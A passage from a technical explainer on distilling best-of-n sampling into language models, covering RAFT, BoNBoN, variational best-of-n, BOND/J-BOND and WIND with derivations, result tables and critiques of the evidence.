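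A larger n lowers the break-even point only slowly, because each training prompt also needs more responses. With n = 64, the break-even point is about 114,000 queries, and it can never fall below the number of training prompts. The calculation assumes that the trained model is as good as best-of-8. If it is only as good as best-of-4, it saves 3 generations per query, and the break-even point rises to about 393,000 queries.

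A developer who plans to keep using best-of-n needs a different kind of training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to do well when best-of-n picks from its responses. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a model trained this way learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, giving best-of-n more to choose from.

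### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to collect its winning responses and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. With π_n again standing for the best-of-n policy, the loss is

$$L_{\text{win}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_n(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The loss equals the entropy of π_n, which training can't change, plus KL(π_n‖π_θ), so it is smallest when π_θ is the best-of-n policy. Reaching this minimum exactly requires unlimited data and a network that can represent that policy.

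With limited data, the method learns slowly. Before training, π_θ is π_ref, so the loss exceeds its minimum by KL(π_n‖π_ref), which is 1.20 nats for n = 8. If a typical response has 100 tokens and each adds about 1 nat to the loss, the total loss is about 100 nats. Only about 1% of that comes from the difference between winners and ordinary responses, and random variation between responses can easily hide this difference.

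The method also discards n − 1 of every n responses, although comparing the best response with a rejected one would show more directly what the reward favors. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this kind of training as a version of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. Without a baseline, a response with a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the update, so training never directly lowers the probability of rejected responses.

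Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on best-of-n winners improved only marginally on the reference model. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) tried this method with n from 10 to 600 and found that the models moved too far from π_ref for the reward they gained. Chen and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses can move it much farther than the target policy requires.

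### Repeating the process in RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, fine-tune on winners repeatedly. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw n responses from the current model for each of 2,048 prompts.
2. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on these winners for two epochs.

A single round of fine-tuning can at best match best-of-n from the starting model, but repeating it raises the limit. If the fine-tuning were perfect, two rounds with n = 8 would produce best-of-64, because the best of eight winners, each chosen from eight draws, is the best of 64 draws, and a third round would produce best-of-512. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this idealized process converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When a single reward decides every comparison, that policy returns only top-scoring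 responses.

Actual training falls far short of this. Dong and colleagues started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and an average reward of 0.77. With n = 8, training for 15 to 18 rounds raised the average to 2.14, but best-of-8 applied to the starting model scored 2.48. With n = 32, the trained model reached 2.29, compared with 3.43 for best-of-32. These comparisons are approximate because the trained models were scored in a fixed test setup, which may differ from the one used to generate training responses.

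RAFT did better against PPO. The n = 32 model reached a reward of 2.29, against 2.08 for PPO with a KL penalty of 0.1, and human judges preferred its answers on 66 of 100 prompts, with 14 losses and 20 ties. Against PPO with a penalty of 0.05, it won 44 and lost 32. It also trained in about 7 hours, against 8.7 for the fastest PPO run. However, memory limits forced the team to train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. They also did not compare the two methods' rewards at equal KL, so the results don't show which gained more reward per nat of KL.

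RAFT generates responses and trains on them in separate steps, so a model can be trained on another model's highest-scoring responses. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.21 when trained on its own highest-scoring responses, and to 0.74 when trained on the LLaMA model's. Discarding the rest may matter less when the reward is pass or fail. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive with PPO and GRPO on reasoning tasks.

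### The gap between best and worst

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n responses. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which, like DPO, trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Unlike DPO, IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two. The developer normally has to choose this gap, but BoNBoN calculates it from n.

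For a prompt's best and worst responses, define the gap as

$$h_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)}$$

This measures how much training has favored the best response over the worst. If the trained model were exactly the best-of-n policy, the average gap would follow from the reward quantiles u:

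1. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the gap is (n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst).
2. The quantiles of reference responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Among n draws from this distribution, the smallest averages 1/n and the largest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The smallest belongs to the best response and the largest to the worst.
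4. Subtracting cancels the 1/n and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{2\beta_n^*}, \qquad \beta_n^* = \frac{1}{2(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} 1/k}$$

Here β\*_n is IPO's setting for the size of the gap. For n = 8, the sum is 2.593 and the average gap is 7 × 2.593 = 18.15 nats, so β\*₈ is 0.0275. Neither the prompt nor the reward appears in the formula, so there is nothing to tune. The contrastive loss is

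$$L_{\text{pair}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta_n^*}\right)^2\right]$$

The table splits the average gap into the rise in the best response's log-probability and the fall in the worst response's.

| n | Average gap (nats) | Rise of the best | Fall of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 18.15 | 1.20 | 16.95 |
| 64 | 298 | 3.17 | 295 |
| 512 | 3,482 | 5.24 | 3,477 |

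Almost all of the gap comes from making the worst response rarer. The increase for the best response equals the KL divergence of best-of-n and grows roughly as log n, while the total gap grows roughly as n log n. At n = 512 the target is very large, although a policy that returned the worst response once in a million times would be almost as good in practice.

Best-of-n minimizes the fine-tuning loss but only approximately minimizes the contrastive loss, although Gui and colleagues state that it minimizes both. The theorem gives the *average* gap under best-of-n, but the squared loss penalizes every pair whose gap differs from that average, and under best-of-n the gap varies widely between pairs. For n = 2, the exact minimizer of the contrastive loss multiplies π_ref by a factor proportional to e^(2u) and wins 65.7% of comparisons with π_ref, against 66.7% for best-of-2.

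The difference is larger for n = 8. A numerical approximation of the minimizer makes the lower half of responses very rare but barely changes the relative proportions within the top third. It wins about 81% of comparisons, compared with 88.9% for best-of-8. A trained network may not reach this minimizer, since it is trained on only one pair per prompt and has to generalize.

### When both answers lose probability

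The contrastive loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall to zero even as both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the best response by 5 nats and that of the worst by 23.15. The gap is then 18.15, the target value, so the loss for this pair is zero. But the best response is now about 150 times less likely than before, whereas best-of-8 should make it more likely.

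The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't control which ones. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, it tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the loss from fine-tuning on winners:

$$L(\theta) = w\,L_{\text{win}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,L_{\text{pair}}(\theta)$$

In the example, the first term penalizes the loss of 5 nats on the best response. Gui and colleagues set w to 0.005 so that the two terms contributed about equally. Even a small weight can be effective, because the contrastive loss stops affecting a pair once its gap reaches the target, and from then on only the fine-tuning term affects how likely the best response is. The fine-tuning term therefore keeps the winning responses likely while the contrastive term lets the model learn from the losing ones.

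### The BoNBoN experiments

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarizing Reddit posts. They started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on the responses that people had preferred. They treated an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth, using it to rank the sampled responses, replace the human labels in the original data and calculate the final win rates.

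"BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling" compares BoNBoN with DPO and IPO at several penalty strengths. Each baseline was trained in two versions, one on the original preference pairs and one on the best and worst of eight responses from the reference model. The second version uses the same data as BoNBoN with n = 8, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the data.

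BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and movement from the reference model, measured by either KL or response length. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but some of those models wrote responses nearly twice as long. Training on the reference model's own best and worst responses also worked substantially better than training on the original pairs. Making β\* five times larger or smaller than the formula's value either lowered the win rate substantially or changed the length much more, so the calculated gap works well in practice.

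The dialogue examples in the paper come from models with win rates of about 85%. Best-of-8 should win 88.9% of the time, so BoNBoN came close to the win rate of the policy it imitates. But the same reward model chose the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows how well BoNBoN optimizes a reward but doesn't show whether true quality also improves.

### A change in length that KL misses

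Response lengths varied widely between the trained models, and Gui and colleagues report that the estimated KL did not reflect this. A large change in length can add little to the KL. Suppose a model stops after each token with probability 2%, so its responses average 50 tokens. Lowering that probability to 1% doubles the average length, which readers would notice at once, but adds only 0.31 nats to the KL, about a quarter of the total for best-of-8.

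Gui and colleagues see this as a reason to imitate best-of-n instead of using a KL penalty. Training with a penalty optimizes against an estimate of KL and can exploit errors in it, while BoNBoN needs no such estimate. Selecting by reward also has no direct effect on length, so best-of-n responses get longer only if the reward favors length or something correlated with it. A model trained to imitate best-of-n keeps this property only to the extent that the imitation succeeds. Training with the contrastive loss alone, for example, produces long responses.

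### Do online methods still have an advantage?

The experiments have no RL baseline. DPO, IPO and BoNBoN are all offline methods, which train on a fixed set of responses, while online methods such as PPO keep drawing new ones. Gui and colleagues suggest that the known advantage of online methods may be "artificial", because best-of-n has nearly the best possible win rate for its KL and an offline method can learn to imitate it. They left testing this to future work.

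The best evidence for the online advantage at the time was a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that they used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and that online training had higher win rates. Other losses and larger models did not remove the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that the study also found that the coverage and quality of the offline data couldn't convincingly explain the gap. These results don't settle the question for BoNBoN, which the study did not test and which derives its own target gap.

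*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to take the suggestion seriously. When a reward model trained on fixed data scores new responses, the scores add no information about what people prefer beyond what was already in that data. In principle, then, one could compute the optimal policy without sampling from the model during training. But this argument doesn't address how training uses the data, which is where the difficulties with the contrastive loss come from. *Humanline* (2025) reports that an online version of DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO, so fresh responses do help in practice.

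Amini and colleagues compared BoNBoN, PPO and their own method, variational best-of-n (vBoN), which uses PPO to bring the model's distribution close to that of best-of-n. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and tried many settings of each method. The table shows each method's share of the models on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other trained model beat on both KL and the listed measure.

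| Method | Share of front, win rate against KL | Share of front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |

BoNBoN tied with ordinary PPO on win rate and did much worse on average reward. It also did worse than DPO, contrary to Gui and colleagues' results. But these shares count models and don't measure how far apart the methods were. DPO had the advantage of training on six responses per prompt, while BoNBoN trained on two. BoNBoN's settings also went up to n = 512, where the average gap is 3,482 nats, although Gui and colleagues had tested it only up to n = 8. Such extreme targets could explain part of its poor result.

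A second experiment used Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, as Gui and colleagues had, but with a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Amini and colleagues tested each model at several sampling temperatures. A temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor likely tokens more strongly. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.75 and 1, their win rates dropped significantly, and their average rewards fell close to the starting model's or below it. PPO and vBoN performed better at these higher temperatures.

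The result at temperature 1 is the most damaging for BoNBoN, because the theory describes the model's unchanged distribution, which is the one sampled at that temperature. A model that had learned the best-of-n distribution would do well without a lower temperature. The drop suggests that training moved some probability to poor responses outside the training pairs, which were then rarely sampled at low temperatures. The fine-tuning term should correct this weakness, but apparently did not do so fully in this experiment.

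These tests are evidence against the suggestion that online methods have no real advantage, at least for small models. The suggestion could still be true for small n, where the target gap is moderate and Gui and colleagues succeeded. Ordinary best-of-n still beat every trained model in both of Amini and colleagues' experiments, so none of these methods yet gives a developer the full benefit of n samples by generating only one.

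## Is distilling best-of-n a form of reinforcement learning?

Whether distilling best-of-n is a form of RL depends on which direction of the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the best-of-n policy π_n it minimizes. Minimizing the backward KL, KL(π‖π_n), is exactly KL-penalized RL with a transformed reward, while minimizing the forward KL, KL(π_n‖π), is fine-tuning on the samples that best-of-n selects. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, variational best-of-n, which uses the ordinary RL algorithm PPO, came closer to best-of-n than the other trained methods.

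### From backward KL to a policy gradient

Sessa and colleagues derive the gradient of the backward KL for responses that can repeat. If they don't repeat, the argument is short:

1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at reward quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so log π_n = log π_ref + log n + (n − 1) log u.
2. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log u] - \log n$$

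3. The last term is constant. Lowering this divergence is therefore the same as raising the average of log u minus KL(π‖π_ref)/(n − 1), which is the KL-penalized RL objective with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1).
4. Differentiating with respect to the weights θ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n) = -(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\log u - \frac{1}{n-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

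The expectation is the REINFORCE update with a KL penalty. It has a minus sign because training moves against this gradient, and the factor n − 1 only changes the step size. One line of the published derivation divides the reward by n − 1 instead of multiplying, but the final formula is correct. If responses can repeat, the reward needs a small correction, which made no significant difference in Sessa and colleagues' experiments.

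A developer with a working RL program can therefore distill best-of-n by replacing each score with the log of its quantile and setting β to 1/(n − 1). This adds the difficulty of estimating the quantile, which depends on how π_ref's other responses to the same prompt would score.

### Covering every good answer or concentrating on a few

If a network can represent π_n exactly, minimizing the KL divergence in either direction gives the same policy. Otherwise the resulting policy depends on the direction. The forward KL averages over best-of-n's responses, so it heavily penalizes a policy for almost never giving a response that best-of-n often returns. The backward KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalizes the policy for giving responses that best-of-n almost never returns.

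Suppose best-of-n nearly always returns one of two good answers, A or B, and the network can represent only the two policies listed below best-of-n in this table.

| Policy | A | B | Bad answer | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread out | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Concentrated | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

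Forward KL is lower for the spread-out policy, even though a fifth of its answers are bad, while backward KL is lower for the concentrated policy, which almost never gives answer B. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and backward KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses.

The two directions also require different data. Minimizing the forward KL requires winners, which take n generations each to produce but can be collected before training. For the backward KL, training has to be online because it uses fresh responses from the current policy.

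### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues use only the backward KL. Their method, vBoN, maximizes

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_n(y \mid x)\right] + H(\pi_\theta)$$

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. They also derive a simpler lower bound on this objective,

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log F_-(y \mid x)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

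where F₋ is again the probability that a reference response scores strictly lower. If responses don't repeat, the bound differs from the objective only by the constant log n. In the movie-review task, models trained on the bound performed almost the same as models trained on the full objective.

To estimate F₋, the team draws M reference responses to each training prompt, scores them before training begins, and computes the fraction that score below a new response. Training then takes about as long as ordinary PPO, and raising n adds no computation because n is only a number in the objective. But the preparation can take a lot of computation, since drawing 200 responses to each of 5,000 prompts requires a million generations.

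The team used a statistical test to compare estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 600 responses. The test detected a difference on 1.14% of prompts with 100 samples, 0.06% with 200, and none with 250. But it compares whole distributions and, with few samples, detects only large differences. It therefore doesn't show that the estimates are precise enough for a large n, because the objective multiplies any error in log F₋ by n − 1. For a response at quantile 0.99, an estimate from 200 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.007, which produces an error in log π_n of about 0.05 nats for n = 8 but 3.6 nats for n = 512.

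Rough estimates seem to be enough when n is small. With n fixed at 10, using more reference responses per prompt generally improved the trained model, but 32 per prompt, which took 10 minutes on one GPU, already gave competitive results.

In the movie-review experiment, vBoN had a larger share of the Pareto front for average reward than PPO on the raw reward. This is surprising because the optimum of the raw-reward objective can't be beaten on that measure. Both methods used PPO, so the log-quantile reward may have been easier to optimize, possibly because quantiles have the same scale on every prompt, while raw rewards can vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

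For summarization, the team trained on posts from two Reddit forums about relationships and tested on those and other forums. Most methods did about equally well on the training forums and the others. At sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, vBoN had significantly higher win rates and rewards than PPO, but at 0.75 and 1 the two had similar win rates. vBoN's advantage had therefore largely disappeared near the training temperature of 0.7.

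The penalties in this comparison may not have matched either. Amini and colleagues describe n = 100 for vBoN and β = 0.05 for PPO as equivalent, but their formula n = 1/β + 1 gives n = 21. Even with the same β, the penalties would have different effects, because raw rewards and log-quantiles have different scales. The comparison uses win rate and reward but not KL, so vBoN may have scored higher because it moved farther from π_ref.

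In one example, each method summarized a post about a couple stuck in a rut, sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The judging model scored the starting model's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, vBoN's 6.79 and best-of-n's 9.18. One example is weak evidence, but the order matches the average results at that temperature.

### BOND mixes both divergences

Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, combines imitation with RL by minimizing a weighted average of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

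$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n)$$

With w = 0, this is fine-tuning on winners, and with w = 1, it is the RL problem that vBoN solves. For values of w between 0 and 1, each update combines a fine-tuning step on a winner with a policy-gradient step on a fresh response. In the example with answers A and B, the concentrated policy scores better on the mix only if w is above 0.85.

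BOND estimates quantiles by Monte Carlo sampling, as vBoN does. It draws several reference responses to the prompt and counts the fraction that score no higher than the response being evaluated. Sessa and colleagues also trained a network to predict the quantile from the prompt and response, using one new reference response per prompt at each training step. The network worked about as well as Monte Carlo sampling in a test with n = 8. Unlike separate counts, such a network could share information between similar prompts.

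The team first tested BOND on XSum, a news summarization task, with a T5 model as the policy. The reward came from another T5 model, which judged whether the summary followed from the article. They used 16 reference responses per prompt to estimate quantiles and tried n = 4, 8 and 16. Setting w to 0.5 kept both divergences from π_n low, while minimizing either one alone did not. It also raised the average log-quantile about as much as w = 1 did, and more than fine-tuning on winners did.

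### Repeating best-of-2

A large n makes distillation difficult. Each winner requires n generations, errors in the quantiles have a larger effect, and too large an n leads to overoptimization. BOND can avoid the first two problems by repeatedly distilling best-of-n with a small n. If each round is perfect, the rounds compound as they do in RAFT, so M rounds of best-of-n produce best-of-n^M. For example, ten rounds of best-of-2 produce best-of-1,024.

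The anchor is the policy that supplies the samples for each round. It starts as π_ref, and after each round the newly trained policy replaces it. A perfect round of best-of-2 moves the policy 0.19 nats from that round's anchor. After ten perfect rounds, the policy is 5.93 nats from π_ref, about three times the sum of the ten individual distances.

On XSum, the team compared direct distillation at n = 4, 8 and 16 with repeated rounds of best-of-2 and best-of-4 distillation, in which they replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps. With direct distillation, the reward leveled off, and it did so earlier for smaller n. With repeated distillation, it kept rising. Repetition therefore made a larger effective n practical, but the trade-off between reward and KL stayed essentially the same.

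### One J-BOND update

J-BOND is the version that Sessa and colleagues built for larger models. It repeats best-of-2 with very few samples and moves the anchor continuously. For each prompt in a batch, one update works as follows:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. For the forward KL, compute the weight change that raises the log-probability of the better anchor response.
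3. For the backward KL, give the policy's response a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses. Otherwise give it 0.
4. Subtract the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the anchor. The penalty weight is 1 because β = 1/(n − 1) and n is 2.
5. Optionally subtract a baseline, such as the average result for the other responses in the batch, and compute the REINFORCE update.
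6. Combine the two changes with weights 1 − w and w, and change the policy.
7. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way, such as 2%, toward the policy's.

Suppose the anchor's responses score 0.4 and 1.2, and the policy's response scores 0.1 and is 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the anchor. The log ratio is 0.41, so the result is −2.77 − 0.41 = −3.18. If the baseline is −0.6, the response has a weight of −2.58 in the update, which makes the response much less likely. If it had scored 0.8, between the two anchor responses, the result would have been −0.41 and the weight 0.19, which would have made the response slightly more likely.

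Two anchor responses are too few to estimate a log-quantile by counting, because the estimated quantile could only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the log of 0 is minus infinity. The simple penalty avoids this problem by roughly matching log u on average, where u is the response's quantile among the anchor's responses. Both anchor samples beat the response with probability (1 − u)², which is a quarter at the median. The penalty must therefore be 4 × log 0.5, or −log 16, for its average at the median to equal log 0.5.

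| Quantile u | Ideal reward, log u | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is close except for the worst responses and those near the top, where J-BOND treats good and excellent responses almost alike. This has little effect in a single round. If training solved the backward part exactly, the policy would beat the anchor in 67.6% of comparisons at a KL of 0.21 nats, compared with 66.7% at 0.19 nats for true best-of-2. Sessa and colleagues also tried rewarding responses that fell between the two anchor samples, but found no benefit.

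A 2% step for the anchor corresponds roughly to replacing it every 50 updates. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, the moving average and the periodic replacement raised the reward equally fast, but the moving average led to a significantly lower KL from π_ref. A faster anchor raised the reward faster. An optional extra KL penalty toward the anchor slowed the policy down and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. (The published pseudocode gives this penalty the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor.)

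### J-BOND against REINFORCE

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. REINFORCE drew two responses per prompt, used the leave-one-out baseline, and was run with KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Its results depended strongly on the penalty, and larger penalties gave less reward and less KL. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL grew steadily, and it gained more reward per nat of KL than REINFORCE did at any of the four penalties.

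The table shows percent accuracy on four benchmarks, then average scores from side-by-side comparisons with answers from three other models. Gemini scored these comparisons from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
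| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

J-BOND's advantage is consistent in direction and large on GSM8K, but tiny in the side-by-side comparisons. Sessa and colleagues call it consistent and significant, but they give no error margins. They also tested several checkpoints of each method and reported the best ones, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

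"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" says a key advantage of J-BOND is that the developer doesn't have to choose n or a fixed penalty β in advance. But the developer still has to decide when to stop training, and stopping later is equivalent to choosing a larger n.

An ablation on Gemma 7B supports mixing the divergences. Of the five weights tested (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), w = 0.5 gave the best trade-off. J-BOND also beat a version of vBoN with n from 4 to 512, but that version used J-BOND's simple penalty instead of vBoN's own quantile estimates. With a fixed anchor, this penalty gives very little information once the policy is good. A policy that had reached best-of-64 would lose to both of two reference responses about once in 2,100 tries, while a policy at best-of-2 of its anchor does so once in six. The result is therefore good evidence for moving the anchor when samples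 are scarce, but it is not evidence against vBoN with accurate quantiles.

According to Sessa and colleagues, Google also used J-BOND to fine-tune the 2024 open models Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1. They report that the instruction-tuned Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 in safety and instruction following. The two models also differ in everything that came before fine-tuning with J-BOND, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well J-BOND works.

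### Repeated distillation as a game

In *Faster WIND*, Yang and colleagues study the long-run result of repeated best-of-n by describing the process as a game between two policies. For each response a policy gives, they take the log of the fraction of the opponent's responses that score no higher. The policy's payoff is the average of these logs minus β times its KL divergence from π_ref. If the opponent were always π_ref, this payoff would be the log-quantile objective. In repeated distillation, the opponent is the latest policy, so the comparison gets harder as the policy improves.

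Yang and colleagues prove that repeated best-of-n converges to a Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of policies in which neither would do better if it alone were changed. Because nothing pulls the policies back toward π_ref, this is the equilibrium for β = 0, the limit described earlier for RAFT. They also analyze a version that mixes π_ref back in at each round by multiplying powers of the old policy, its best-of-n policy and π_ref. With suitable powers, this version converges to an equilibrium for a positive β.

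Mixing in π_ref does not always keep the policy close to π_ref. If responses never repeat, every policy in the sequence is a best-of-m policy for some effective m, which need not be a whole number. Substituting this into the update shows that m settles at β/(β − 1) if β is above 1, so β = 2 leads to best-of-2. If β is 1 or less, m grows without limit. A real model has finitely many responses, so the growth eventually stops, but possibly only after a few top-scoring responses have almost all the probability.

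The paper's own method, WIND (short for win rate dominance), drops the logarithm. Each policy now maximizes its win rate against the other, minus the KL penalty. For β above zero, this game has exactly one equilibrium. If responses don't repeat, the equilibrium's KL from π_ref is

$$\log\left(\beta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right)\right) + \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 this is 2.70 nats, about the same as for best-of-39. WIND therefore has a definite stopping point at values of β where repeated best-of-n would keep going, even with π_ref mixed in.

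Yang and colleagues present WIND as an approximation to repeated best-of-n, and prove that the two equilibria are nearly the same when β is small. But their bound on the difference is useful only if β is much smaller than the probability that π_ref gives to top-scoring responses. If π_ref produces the best response once in a million tries, β would have to be far below one millionth. For a language model with an ordinary β, WIND is better understood as a different, more restrained objective.

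### How fast and how cheap is WIND?

In the idealized version of WIND, each step multiplies the bound on the KL divergence to the equilibrium by 1/(1 + ηβ), where η is a step size no larger than β. The bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to average over earlier ones. Convergence can still be slow, since halving the bound takes about 70 steps when β and η are both 0.1.

The practical version of WIND draws two responses per prompt from the current policy and asks a judge which is better. It then fits the network's output for one of them to a target that combines the old policy, π_ref and the judge's verdict. A single verdict is a noisy estimate of the response's win rate, but the squared-error loss trains the network to predict the average, so each response doesn't need to be compared with many others. J-BOND uses three responses per prompt, so WIND generates a third fewer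 responses for the same number of prompts.

Under several assumptions about the network and its training, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the equilibrium grows as 1/ε². However, the bound contains a factor of at least e^(2/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.1, so the theorem describes how the error shrinks but is not a practical estimate of how much data a developer would need. An inaccurate judge adds an error of up to 2/β times the judge's largest error in win probability.

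Yang and colleagues tested WIND on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They compared it with their own variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, an earlier self-play method that draws more responses per prompt. The table shows scores after the first and third rounds. GPT-4 graded MT-Bench, a test of conversation, out of 10.

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MT-Bench |
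|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 7.99 → 8.20 |
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 8.03 → 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 7.86 → 7.78 |

WIND improved on all three tests and took less time to generate its training data than the other methods. But the differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the sampling error on a single score is about 1.2 points. On a fourth benchmark, MMLU, no method's score changed by more than about 0.1 points between the first and third rounds. The J-BOND variant's decline on MT-Bench is weak evidence that repeated distillation does harm, because the decline is also small and the variant isn't the original algorithm.

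### What the distilled model loses

A distilled policy only approximates best-of-n, and the error can be hard to see from the objective. By the earlier shortfall formula, a policy whose log-quantile objective is within 0.01 of the maximum for n = 64 can still be 0.63 nats from best-of-64.

The approximation can also lose best-of-n's cap on how much more likely a response can become. Suppose the reward model badly overrates the one-in-a-million response from earlier, which best-of-64 returns at most 64 times in a million. A trained policy that otherwise matched best-of-64 but returned this response 1% of the time would return it at least 156 times as often as best-of-64 does. Its backward KL from best-of-64 could still be as low as 0.04 nats, and its forward KL about 0.01. Neither divergence penalizes such errors strongly, so a distilled policy can be close to best-of-n by both measures and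 still be much more vulnerable to rare mistakes in the reward.

A developer can avoid these losses by keeping best-of-n and training the model for it. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this by applying RL to max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses.

Moving the anchor removes another safeguard. In J-BOND, the KL penalty and the optional extra KL penalty both pull the policy toward the anchor, and nothing pulls it back toward π_ref. Each perfect round of best-of-2 doubles the effective n, which adds about 0.69 nats of KL once n is large. This fits the steady growth in KL that Sessa and colleagues observed on Gemma. The policy can therefore stay close to the anchor while moving far from π_ref.

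The compute needed for sampling normally discourages developers from choosing an extremely large n, but repeated distillation removes that obstacle. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 with perfect distillation are equivalent to best-of-65,536. That is about 10 nats from π_ref, roughly where OpenAI saw true quality begin to fall under RL. In the earlier example with one overrated response in a thousand, quality would peak after five rounds, and by the tenth it would be lower than for a single draw from π_ref.

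Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to exploit, but their Gemma experiments don't test this directly because they measure the reward being optimized but no independent gold reward. Repeated rounds can still make a response common if the reward model overrates it and ranks it first. A developer can save a checkpoint after each round and keep the one with the highest true quality, which amounts to choosing n after training instead of before. The developer could also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds, which reduced overoptimization in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with PPO.

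## What changes when the reward can be checked?

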